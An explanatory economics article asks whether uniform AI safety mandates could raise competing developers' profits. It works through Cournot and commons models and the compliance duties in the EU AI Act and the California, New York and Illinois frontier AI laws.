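# Can mandatory safety costs raise the profits of competing AI developers?

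## What does a safety mandate cost an AI developer, and how could a cost help the firms that pay it?

A uniform safety mandate legally requires every company competing to develop AI models to bear the same safety cost or meet the same safety standard. The European Union and three American states have enacted safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testing, documentation, audits and security cost money, so one would expect a mandate to lower the profits of every company under it.

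In economic theory, a cost that falls on every company can raise their profits. A company that raises only its own costs loses because it spends more while its competitors carry on as before or expand at its expense. When every company's costs rise together, each has a reason to cut back, and each gains when the others do. Under some conditions, that gain is larger than the added cost.

### How a cost can raise profits

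The argument depends on the difference between marginal and fixed costs. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of output or effort, such as a somewhat larger training run. Fixed cost does not change with output or effort. A company deciding how much to develop compares the extra revenue with the extra cost, so marginal cost affects its decision. A fixed cost reduces profit by the same amount whatever the company decides, so it changes behaviour only if it is large enough to drive the company out of the market.

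Take two developers, each choosing between a large and a small development programme. If both stay small, each earns $6 billion a year. If one goes large while the other stays small, the large one takes most of the customers and earns $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for its rival. If both go large, they divide much the same customers at far greater expense, and each earns $3 billion. (The numbers are made up for illustration.)

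Each firm earns more by going large, whether its rival also goes large ($3 billion instead of $2 billion) or doesn't ($8 billion instead of $6 billion). So both go large and earn $3 billion each, although each would earn $6 billion if neither did. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose a law requires safety work that costs $4 billion for a large programme and $1 billion for a small one. The table compares one developer's profit under that law with its profit under a law that costs a flat $1 billion.

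| Own programme | Rival's programme | No mandate ($bn) | Cost grows with the programme ($bn) | Flat cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Small | Large | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | Small | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Small | Small | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Under the growing cost, each developer earns more by staying small, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay small, and each earns $5 billion after safety costs, $2 billion more than before the law.

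That result is the sum of two effects. The direct effect is the profit a firm loses because its own costs rise, if its rivals' behaviour doesn't change. If the rival stayed large, a developer could earn at most $1 billion under the law, so the direct effect is a loss of $2 billion. The strategic effect is the profit a firm gains because the same cost makes its rivals cut output or effort. Here the rival shrinks its programme, which raises the developer's profit from $1 billion to $5 billion, a gain of $4 billion.

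A developer that took on the cost alone would get only the direct effect. Its rival, free of the cost, would stay large, and the rival's profit would rise from $3 billion to $8 billion. The flat cost also has only a direct effect. Going large remains the better choice for both developers, and each one's profit falls from $3 billion to $2 billion.

This result depends on the example's numbers. Two large programmes bring in barely more revenue than two small ones. If large programmes had opened up new markets, both developers would have given up that revenue by staying small, and the mandate could have lowered both their profits. The cost also has to be big enough to change a decision. If the law had added only half a billion dollars to the cost of going large, both developers would have gone large anyway and paid the extra amount. Real companies can adjust the size of their programmes gradually,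 so a small marginal cost would make them cut back slightly, even though it changes nothing in the example.

### What the laws require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, the broad models behind products such as chatbots, since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2026, the EU postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, but the duties on model providers already apply.

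The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models that it classes as carrying systemic risk, meaning that they could cause harm on a wide scale. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties as evaluations, adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse the model), risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, and cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

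California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), mainly requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must update the framework every year, report risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). They have 15 days to report a safety incident, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts these terms with earlier, heavier ones that required annual third-party audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

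New York's RAISE Act, in the final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same framework and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can do much of the writing once. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the remaining duties. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys each new or modified frontier model. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, and renew a statement of its ownership every two years. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

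Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the disclosure and whistleblower duties start then. The framework and annual independent audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor tests whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements and may see unredacted material, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This compliance check should cost much less than repeating the developer's model evaluations.

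Keith reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), that Congress has passed no comprehensive federal AI law. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws and to add audit duties where AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For now, only the European and Californian duties are binding.

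### What compliance costs

There are few good estimates of what safety mandates cost AI developers. Rinehart (2025) called the economic impact of AI rules largely unexplored in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The figure usually cited for frontier developers, 1 to 2% of training cost, comes from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

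Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company doing similar work at higher salaries. He compared this with his estimate of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6, which put safety testing at about a thousandth of the training cost. He then asked people who work in AI labs, who told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added "maybe another 1%" for third-party audits and checks on the location of chips, which might be required later.

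The estimate consists of two guessed budgets, a guessed training bill and some informal advice, with no data from any developer's accounts. In dollars, 1% of the assumed training bill is $250 million to $750 million, far above the $25 million for testing that Alexander started from. The percentage also depends heavily on the size of the training run. For a $1 billion run, the same $25 million would be 2.5%, before any tenfold adjustment.

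Alexander does not compare the cost with revenue or capital spending. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $25 million is about 0.1% of revenue and $250 million is 1.25%. He describes companies such as Google and Microsoft as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and $250 million is 0.25% of $100 billion in such spending. These ratios are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and they do not describe any particular company.

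The main objection to Alexander's estimate is that evaluators and lawyers slow everyone else down. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that speed of iteration matters more than the wage bill. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5%, but in the blogger's view strains the business by far more than 2.5%. The post doesn't measure that strain, and several of the laws it lists concern algorithmic discrimination or deepfakes, which have little to do with frontier safety. Alexander's tenfold adjustment was also meant to cover delay. Still, the objection concerns the part of the estimate with the least evidence. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) makes a broader version of it that includes the output companies forgo and the projects they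 never start, but it doesn't put a figure on the cost to frontier developers either.

The cost of a mandate can also be overstated, because it includes only what the mandate adds to spending the developer would have chosen anyway. Strange Loop Canon's post notes that the major labs already spend enormous sums on evaluation and monitoring. New York accepts a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the "system card" that describes a new model, so a developer that already publishes this information has little extra to write.

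Larger figures in the public debate measure things other than what a safety mandate costs an AI developer. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to AI system expenses, but the examples around that figure are hiring tools under anti-bias and record-keeping rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes.

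For frontier developers, 1 to 2% is therefore a rough order of magnitude for visible costs, with the cost of delay essentially unknown.

### What decides whether the cost pays for itself

Whether such a mandate could raise developers' profits depends on how total revenue responds to their combined effort, what form the cost takes, and whether all competitors bear it.

Aggregate effort is the sum of all firms' effort, which in an AI race is their combined spending on development. When every developer spends less, the industry loses little revenue if the extra spending mostly moved customers between developers, but much more if it created new uses for AI that customers would pay for. Economists have worked out the exact conditions on revenue under which a common cost raises every firm's profit, and these conditions are strict.

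The current laws impose costs in a form that looks unlikely to help developers. A framework, its yearly update, an ownership statement and an annual audit cost roughly the same however much a developer spends on training. Transparency reports and pre-release tests recur with each model, so their cost grows with the number of releases, and probably with capability, since a stronger model needs more testing. Incident reporting costs more as use grows. But none of the four laws charges a developer by the chip or by the dollar of development spending, so they barely change the price of a bigger training run. Most of the visible cost therefore acts like the flat cost in the table, with a direct effect and hardly any strategic effect to offset it. Delay could work differently, because it slows the race itself.

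The laws cover many developers, but not all. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the state laws to work as a national standard because developers deploy their models nationwide. The Commission also sent information requests to Chinese companies, according to Arab48. But the state laws exempt developers below certain sizes, and none of the four laws covers a foreign rival that sells only at home. A competitor that is covered can also choose not to comply. State fines of $1 million to $3 million are small compared with a compliance bill of $250 million, so a developer that considered only these amounts might prefer the fines. The maximum European fine is much harder to ignore, since 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

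## When does a higher unit cost raise every firm's profit in a Cournot market?

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the total quantity sets the price. A firm that expands lowers the price its rivals receive, but it ignores their loss. The firms therefore produce more, and earn less, than they would if a single owner ran them all. A cost that makes every firm cut back moves total output towards the level that is most profitable for the industry. Whether the firms' profits rise despite the added cost depends on how sharply the price rises as output falls.

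### From a higher cost to a higher price

Suppose n identical firms each produce q units at a constant cost of c per unit. Total output is Q = nq, and P is the price at which customers buy exactly that amount. Each firm makes a profit of (P − c)q.

One more unit brings a firm the price P, but it also slightly lowers the price of the q units the firm already sells. The slope of the demand curve, P′, measures that fall and is negative. A firm expands until its extra revenue equals its extra cost:

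P + qP′ = c

To find out what happens when c rises, replace q with Q/n and let Q change. For each extra unit of total output, the left side changes by P′(n + 1 − E)/n, where

E = −QP″/P′

E is the curvature of demand, and P″ is the rate at which the demand curve's slope changes. E is zero when the curve is straight. It is positive when the curve is steeper at high prices than at low ones, so that each further unit cut from output raises the price by more than the last.

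The left side has to rise by as much as c does. Total output therefore changes by n/[P′(n + 1 − E)] for each unit of extra cost. Multiplying by the slope P′ gives the pass-through, the change in price per unit of change in marginal cost:

pass-through = n/(n + 1 − E)

Pass-through is greater than 1 exactly when E is greater than 1, however many firms there are. A $1 rise in unit cost then raises the price by more than $1.

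The formula holds only if E is below n + 1, because otherwise the market has no stable equilibrium. Suppose all the firms produce slightly more than the equilibrium amount. If E is below n + 1, each firm earns less from its last unit than that unit costs, so it cuts back and the market returns to equilibrium. If E is above n + 1, each firm would instead expand, moving output further from equilibrium.

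### From a higher price to a higher profit

A price rise larger than the cost increase doesn't guarantee higher profits, because the firms also sell less. Separating the direct effect from the strategic effect shows how far the price rise must exceed the cost increase for profits to rise.

If unit cost rises by a small amount and rivals don't change their output, a firm loses that amount on each of its q units. Adjusting its own output barely helps, because it was already producing the most profitable quantity. The direct effect on profit is therefore −q per unit of extra cost.

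The firm's n − 1 rivals make (n − 1)/n of the industry's cut in output, so they cause the same fraction of the price rise, which comes to (n − 1)/(n + 1 − E). The firm earns that on q units. Adding the two effects gives

change in profit per unit of extra cost = q(E − 2)/(n + 1 − E)

The denominator is positive in any stable market. Profit therefore rises when E is greater than 2 and falls when E is less than 2, for any number of firms above one. Seade (1983), in *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly*, derived both thresholds, and returned to the subject in *Profitable Cost Increases and the Shifting of Taxation* (1985). (E above 2 also means that total revenue is convex in output, the condition in a more general theorem by the economists Matthew Kotchen and Stephen Salant.)

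A higher unit cost never raises a monopolist's profit. A monopolist has no rivals that would cut their output, so only the direct effect remains. It could have produced its new, smaller output before the cost rose and earned more from it. A perfect cartel doesn't gain either, because it already restricts output as a monopolist would. Competing firms can gain because the higher cost leads them to restrict output in a way they couldn't achieve by themselves. Quirmbach (1986), in *Comparative Statics for Oligopoly*, notes that higher costs can raise profits in competitive industries but not under perfect collusion.

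In a stable market with two firms, a small rise in unit cost raises profits if E is between 2 and 3. With ten firms, E can be anywhere between 2 and 11. Seade inferred from this wider range that profitable cost increases might be about as likely as unprofitable ones, if economists are right to assume that demand has a constant elasticity. But a wider range doesn't show how often real markets fall inside it. For a given E, the gain also shrinks as firms are added. If E is 3, each $1 of a small rise in unit cost adds $1 of profit per unit sold with three firms, but only 12.5 cents with ten.

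### Three markets with three firms

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If this elasticity is the same at every price, E equals 1 + 1/elasticity. E is then greater than 2 exactly when the elasticity is below 1, which means customers spend more in total when the price rises. The table applies the model to three firms under a straight demand curve and two curves with constant elasticity.

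| Demand | E | Unit cost | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | 0 | 10 → 20 | 32.5 → 40 | 22.5 → 20 | 506 → 400 |
| Q = 100/P (elasticity 1) | 2 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.5 → 1.8 | 22.2 → 18.5 | 11.1 → 11.1 |
| Q = 100P^(−0.5) (elasticity 0.5) | 3 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 3.0 → 3.6 | 19.2 → 17.6 | 38.5 → 42.2 |

In the linear market, the price rises by only 7.5 when unit cost rises by 10. If a firm's rivals had kept their output at 22.5 units each, its profit would have fallen from 506 to 306, even after it adjusted its own output. The rivals' output cuts raise its profit to 400, making up for less than half of that loss.

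When the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by three times the increase in cost. If its rivals kept their output constant, a firm's profit would fall from 38.5 to 34.8. Because they cut output, its profit rises to 42.2 instead.

With an elasticity of exactly one, customers spend 100 in total whatever the price. The firms mark up their costs by the same percentage as before, so a third of that 100 is still profit, and each firm still earns 11.1.

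When demand has constant elasticity, a 1% rise in unit cost changes profit by about (1 − elasticity)%. At an elasticity of 0.5, a safety rule that added 2% to unit cost would raise profits by about 1%. At an elasticity of 1.5, it would lower them by about 1%.

A low elasticity alone isn't enough to raise profits. At the starting price in the linear market, the elasticity is 0.48, almost the same as the 0.5 in the last row, yet profits fall. This is because customers in the linear market become more sensitive to each further percentage increase as the price goes up, which limits how far it can rise. In the last row, the elasticity stays at 0.5 however high the price goes. No real market can behave that way at every price, because a cartel could then raise its revenue without limit by selling less and less.

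Profits can rise in the linear market if the extra cost is not the same on every unit. Suppose the law exempted each firm's first 15 units from the extra cost of 10. Each firm would still produce 20 units, because its last unit would still cost 20, but it would save 150 on the exempt units and earn 550, more than the original 506. Quirmbach's analysis shows more generally that when E is below 2, a common cost can raise profits only if it raises marginal cost by more than average cost. Seade's threshold applies to a cost that is the same on every unit.

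### Who pays

Customers pay for the firms' gain. In the market with an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 189.7 in total after the cost increase, up from 173.2, and get about 9% fewer units. Of the additional 16.5, 5.5 covers the rise in the firms' total costs, and the firms keep 11.0 as profit.

Customers lose more than the increase in their bill, because they also give up some purchases. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 33.1, three times the firms' gain. Quirmbach also finds that the price rises and consumer surplus falls whenever identical firms face a higher marginal cost. Neither calculation includes any benefit from the safety work itself, which could make up for the loss if it prevented serious harm.

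The firms also keep their gain only while new competitors stay out. Seade's model fixes the number of firms, and he points out that higher profits would attract entrants until the extra profit disappeared.

### Seade's oil companies

Seade's real-world example is the "Seven Sisters", the seven companies that dominated the oil industry. Their profits rose sharply after the exporting countries in OPEC sharply raised the price of crude oil in 1973. Seade doubted a popular explanation, that the companies had learned to collude during the crisis, because they'd had the same incentives and opportunities to do so before.

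His model offers another explanation. In 1973–75, drivers and factories had few ways to use less oil, so the short-run elasticity of demand was low, and the companies could raise prices by more than their costs rose. As customers adjusted, demand became more elastic and profits fell back.

Seade meant this only as an illustration, not as a serious analysis of the oil industry. He called his own view of the figures casual and hoped to find more precise ones. He also warned that the model ignores inventories, which could explain part of the profits without any change in competition, because a company that already held crude bought at the old price could sell it at the new one. The example shows that common costs and profits can rise together, but it doesn't establish why they did.

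### Is AI a Cournot market?

The natural unit of output for an AI developer is the token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Developers also bill business customers by the token. A rule that required a safety filter on every request would raise the cost of each token, but one that required an annual audit would not.

AI developers publish prices and let customers decide how much to use, which looks like price competition. Cournot's model could still describe the result if they first had to choose how much capacity to build. Kreps and Scheinkman analyse this kind of competition in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*. In their model, two identical firms build capacity at the same time. Each then sees what the other has built and sets a price, and customers buy from the cheaper firm until it runs out of capacity.

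With the demand curve P = 100 − Q and a cost of 10 per unit of capacity, each firm in the two-stage market builds 30 units and charges 40, exactly as in Cournot competition. Neither firm gains by undercutting, because it already sells everything it can produce. Charging more would lower a firm's revenue, because if the other sells 30 units, its own revenue rises with each unit it sells up to 35. Without the capacity limit, the two would have undercut each other until the price reached 10.

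Building data centres resembles this first stage in some ways, because AI developers have to secure chips and electricity before they can serve customers and can't expand quickly when demand rises. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models. It finds that faster service from a provider was associated with slightly lower use, which the researchers interpret as a sign of limited capacity, because more requests slow the service down. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

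Other features of the AI market fit the Cournot model less well. A developer can move chips between training new models and serving customers, and better software lets the same chips produce more tokens, so a data centre doesn't fix output as a factory might. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, prices also adjust to the available capacity. But Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of closed-source models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners, changed in only 1.8% of weekly observations. When demand outgrows capacity, a developer that keeps its price has to limit use or let the service slow down.

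The theorem also doesn't cover the cases where a mandate would be profitable. Its proof assumes a concave demand curve, on which E is zero or negative, so a uniform unit cost would lower profits. Kreps and Scheinkman say that weaker assumptions would do, but these still require each firm to produce less when its rival produces more. With two identical firms, that requirement fails once E exceeds 2. Their argument therefore gives a reason to use Cournot's model for industries that build capacity first, but it doesn't show that a cost increase could be profitable in such an industry. They didn't claim that their model described any important real market, and they considered the choice between the two kinds of competition an empirical question.

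### How demand for AI responds to its price

A uniform mandate raises the cost of every model, so the relevant elasticity is that of demand for AI as a whole. Demand for a single model is more elastic, because customers can switch to a competitor if only one developer raises its price, but can only pay more or use less AI if every developer does. Most of the available data is on demand for single models.

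Demirer and colleagues also measured elasticity at the level of individual sellers. Anyone can run an open-source model, so several companies often sell access to the same one at different prices. The researchers compared daily token use across these sellers, in 32,539 observations. The elasticity was 0.55 with no adjustment for differences between models. This understates the effect of price, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. The elasticity was 1.11 when the researchers compared sellers of the same model on the same day and adjusted for lasting differences between sellers.

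The 1.11 figure is the elasticity for one seller of one open-source model, whose customers can get the identical model elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is "substantially smaller", but they don't estimate it. It could easily be below one, where a higher unit cost raises profits if the elasticity is constant. The 1.11 estimate has a standard error of 0.22, and part of the response it measures comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers.

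*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This implies a much lower elasticity, about 0.06, but it comes from comparing different models, so it has the same problem as the unadjusted 0.55. It also doesn't fit Cournot's model with a realistic number of firms. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly the level of a market with five equal firms. Five Cournot competitors facing an elasticity of 0.06 would each earn more by cutting output, and would keep cutting until customers became more sensitive to price. If elasticity is constant, a market with five firms is stable only if the elasticity is above 0.2.

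None of these studies measures E, and the regression by Demirer and colleagues can't show whether customers become more or less sensitive as prices rise, because it assumes that elasticity is the same at every price. There is some reason to expect customers to become less sensitive. *State of AI* describes a market divided between cost-sensitive users and customers who pay for premium models in critical work. If higher prices drove away mainly the first group, the remaining customers would be less sensitive on average, and E would be higher than the elasticity alone suggests. But the remaining customers might become more sensitive if prices rose further, as on the straight demand curve.

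Demirer and colleagues based their estimates on day-to-day price changes, but a company may need months to decide whether to build a product on AI. They found that the price of a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, while use grew enormously. Better models and wider awareness explain some of that growth, so it doesn't give a long-run elasticity, but they allow that demand may respond much more over several years. If so, a mandate could raise profits at first and lower them later, much as Seade believed had happened to the oil companies.

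The data also covers only businesses that pay by the token, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter. Someone with a monthly chatbot subscription pays nothing extra for another question, so a higher cost per token affects them only if the developer changes the subscription price or usage limits.

### What changes when firms compete on price

If capacity doesn't limit developers' output, they may compete directly on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. With identical products and equal costs, a firm that charges more than its unit cost loses all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival, so the price falls to cost and no firm makes a profit. Raising every firm's unit cost equally then raises the price by the same amount, and profits stay at zero.

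Pass-through is therefore a poor guide to profit. A paper summarised in Stockholm University's *Jonas Häckner and Mathias Herzing publish in Economics Letters* (2022) finds higher pass-through under price competition than under Cournot competition. That is true of the linear market above, where pass-through is 75% under Cournot and would be 100% if the firms competed on price. With an elasticity of 0.5, Cournot pass-through is 300%, so the order reverses. Under price competition, firms avoid a loss by passing on the full cost increase, but their profit stays at zero.

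Sellers of the same open-source model come closest to this case. At the end of 2025, at least ten companies sold access to each of 14 open-source models, according to Demirer and colleagues. Even there, prices for the same model varied widely, partly because some sellers were faster.

Developers whose products differ can charge more than their costs. Suppose three developers sell subscriptions to 300 customers, and each customer buys exactly one, choosing based on features and price differences. Each developer has 100 customers and charges $30 for a subscription that costs it $10 to provide, so it earns $2,000. If a mandate adds $10 to each developer's cost per subscription and all three raise their price to $40, the price differences are unchanged, so nobody switches. Each developer still earns $20 per customer, or $2,000 in total.

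The developers also have no reason to choose another price. Before the mandate, each had set its price where a slight increase would lose as much profit from departing customers as it gained from the rest. At $40, each developer's margin is the same as before and its customers react to price differences in the same way, so the loss and gain are still equal. The mandate therefore leaves profits unchanged, and customers pay its full cost.

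The result depends on every customer buying a subscription whatever the price. If some would rather go without, a common price rise shrinks the market, and profits can fall or rise. Anderson, de Palma and Kreider show in *Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly* that a tax on firms that sell different products and compete on price can raise the price by more than the tax and increase short-run profits. As in Seade's model, the outcome depends on the curvature of demand, and they find that their analysis largely agrees with the Cournot results.

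Closed-source AI models look more like differentiated products than identical ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed-source models with the same score on an index of capability tests, yet supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models hardly changed. Many customers evidently stay with a developer for reasons other than price.

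If those customers also kept up their use when every developer raised its price, a uniform cost per token would have little effect on profits. Developers outside the mandate would make that less likely, because customers could switch to them to avoid the price rise without using less AI. The effect on the covered firms' profits depends on the elasticity of demand for their models as a group, which is higher than the elasticity for the whole market and rises with every good substitute that the mandate leaves out.

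## What do Kotchen and Salant's conditions on total revenue and aggregate effort say?

In a Cournot market, buyers pay for any gain the firms make from a common cost. Competitors who share a natural resource can gain from such a cost without charging anyone more, because the resource may yield more when they all use it less. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) derives the conditions under which this happens. Its theorem includes Seade's result for Cournot markets as a special case.

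### Sharing a common-pool resource

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is open to several users, and what one user takes leaves less for the others. Faysse (2005) quotes a definition by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, who add that keeping people out is especially costly. Their definition includes resources that people have built, and it doesn't depend on who owns them.

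If anyone may enter, users keep arriving until none of them makes a profit. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, illustrates this with boats that share a fixed catch. If the catch is worth $100 a day and a boat costs $20 a day to run, a single boat makes a profit of $80. With five boats, each takes in $20 and makes no profit, although one boat could have caught all the fish.

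Kotchen and Salant study a case between open access and a single owner. There are n identical users, and no one else can enter. Each user chooses an amount of effort x, such as days at sea, at a cost of c per unit. Together they put in aggregate effort X and earn total revenue R(X). A user who supplies a tenth of the effort gets a tenth of the revenue, so each one's profit is

profit = A(X)x − cx

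where A(X) is average revenue, R(X)/X. Average revenue falls as aggregate effort rises, so every extra day at sea makes the other users' days less productive. The price of fish is fixed for now, which means that revenue rises and falls with the catch.

The extra cost can be a tax on effort, such as a licence fee that the government keeps. It can also be a rule that makes effort less productive, such as a ban on certain gear or a closed season. Both reduce the users' profit in the same way.

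### Why the result depends on convex revenue

A user decides how much effort to put in as a Cournot firm decides how much to produce, with average revenue in place of the price. If A′ is the slope of average revenue, which is negative, each user expands until

A + xA′ = c

When c rises slightly for everyone, the direct effect is a loss of x per unit of extra cost, and the strategic effect is a gain, because the other users' cutbacks raise average revenue. The two add up to the same formula as in the Cournot market, where E = −XA″/A′ is now the curvature of average revenue:

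change in profit per unit of extra cost = x(E − 2)/(n + 1 − E)

The second derivative of total revenue is R″ = 2A′ + XA″ = A′(2 − E). Since A′ is negative, R″ is positive exactly when E is greater than 2. A small rise in cost therefore raises every user's profit exactly when total revenue is convex at the equilibrium.

Substituting the equilibrium condition into the profit formula gives a shorter proof, which also works for large cost increases:

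profit per user = [R(X) − XR′(X)]/n²

The cost has dropped out, so it affects profit only by changing X. For each unit that X falls, the expression in brackets rises by XR″. Profit therefore rises as effort falls if revenue is convex, meaning that each further unit cut from aggregate effort reduces industry revenue by less than the unit before it, or increases it by more.

According to the working paper's abstract, total revenue must be "decreasing and convex" in aggregate effort. Total revenue doesn't have to be decreasing for the theorem to hold, provided that average revenue falls. The abstract of the journal version, Kotchen and Salant's *A free lunch in the commons* (2011), mentions only convexity.

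A made-up example with two users shows the difference. Let total revenue be R(X) = X + 12 + 4/X, where X is aggregate effort. R is convex throughout and rises with effort whenever X is above 2. When unit cost goes from 2 to 3, aggregate effort falls from 6 to 3. Total revenue falls by 2.3, but the users together spend 3 less on effort, so each one's profit rises from 3.33 to 3.67.

Decreasing revenue isn't enough by itself either. Schiff (2020), in *Low, High and Super Congestion of an Open-Access Natural Resource*, models an economy with 19 units of labour, where L units of labour extract L(10 − L) units of a resource. Under open access, 9.5 units of labour go into extraction and produce only 4.75 units of output. An optimal tax cuts labour in extraction to 4.2 and raises output to 24.4. Output falls as effort rises over much of this curve, but the curve is concave everywhere.

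If ten identical users on Schiff's curve sell at a fixed price of 1, raising their cost per unit of effort from 1 to 2 increases their combined output by a third, from 14.9 to 19.8, but lowers each user's profit from 0.67 to 0.53. They use less effort in total, but the amount they spend on it rises by more than their revenue.

A single owner, like a monopolist, can't gain from a higher cost. With several users, total revenue can be convex even where each user's own profit peaks, because each controls only part of the total effort. The working paper's main assumption for a unique equilibrium is too strong because, read literally, it makes total revenue concave at every level of effort, which excludes the case the theorem is about. A weaker assumption in a footnote, that each user's own profit peaks wherever the equilibrium condition holds, is enough.

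### A fishery with ten users

Kotchen and Salant's example starts from a standard model of a fish population. The stock grows quickly when it is of middling size and slowly when it is very small or close to the most the sea can support. The catch depends on the stock and on fishing effort. In the long run, the users catch each year what the stock adds, which gives a sustainable catch of

F(X) = 10(X^0.2 − 0.5X^0.4)

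The price of fish is set to 1, so total revenue equals the catch. The catch rises until effort reaches 1 and then declines, because heavier fishing leaves too small a stock. The curve is concave for effort below 4.214 and convex above it.

At a cost of 0.50 per unit, a single owner would choose an effort of about 0.48, the efficient level. Open access would raise effort to about 7.5, where revenue just covers cost. Three competing users are enough to raise aggregate effort above 4.214, into the convex part of the curve. The table shows what happens to ten users as the cost rises.

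| Cost per unit of effort | Aggregate effort | Total catch | Total cost | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.77 | 3.91 | 3.39 | 0.0528 |
| 0.75 | 5.00 | 4.28 | 3.75 | 0.0533 |
| 0.93 | 4.21 | 4.44 | 3.91 | 0.0533 |
| 2.00 | 2.17 | 4.86 | 4.34 | 0.0525 |
| 9.33 | 0.48 | 4.90 | 4.44 | 0.0467 |

Raising the cost from 0.50 to 0.75 cuts effort by 26%, increases the catch by 9% and raises each user's profit by slightly less than 1%. The direct effect alone would have eliminated each user's entire profit. If one user had to pay 0.75 while the other nine kept their effort unchanged, even its first unit of effort would earn only 0.66, less than the cost, so it would stop fishing and earn nothing. The others' cutbacks raise its profit from zero to 0.0533.

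The gain in profit is small because the higher cost offsets nearly all the extra revenue. The catch is worth 0.366 more, but the users spend 0.361 more on effort, even though they put in less of it. Profit peaks at a cost of 0.93, where effort reaches the inflection point, but this peak is only 1% above profit's starting level.

The gain is larger when effort initially costs very little. If effort were free, the ten users would overfish until each earned only 0.042. A cost that reduced their effort to the inflection point would raise each user's earnings to 0.053, a gain of 28%.

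Kotchen and Salant contrast their result with the Porter hypothesis, the disputed claim that strict environmental rules make firms more profitable by pushing them to innovate. Profits in the fishery rise only because effort costs more, without anyone finding a better way to fish.

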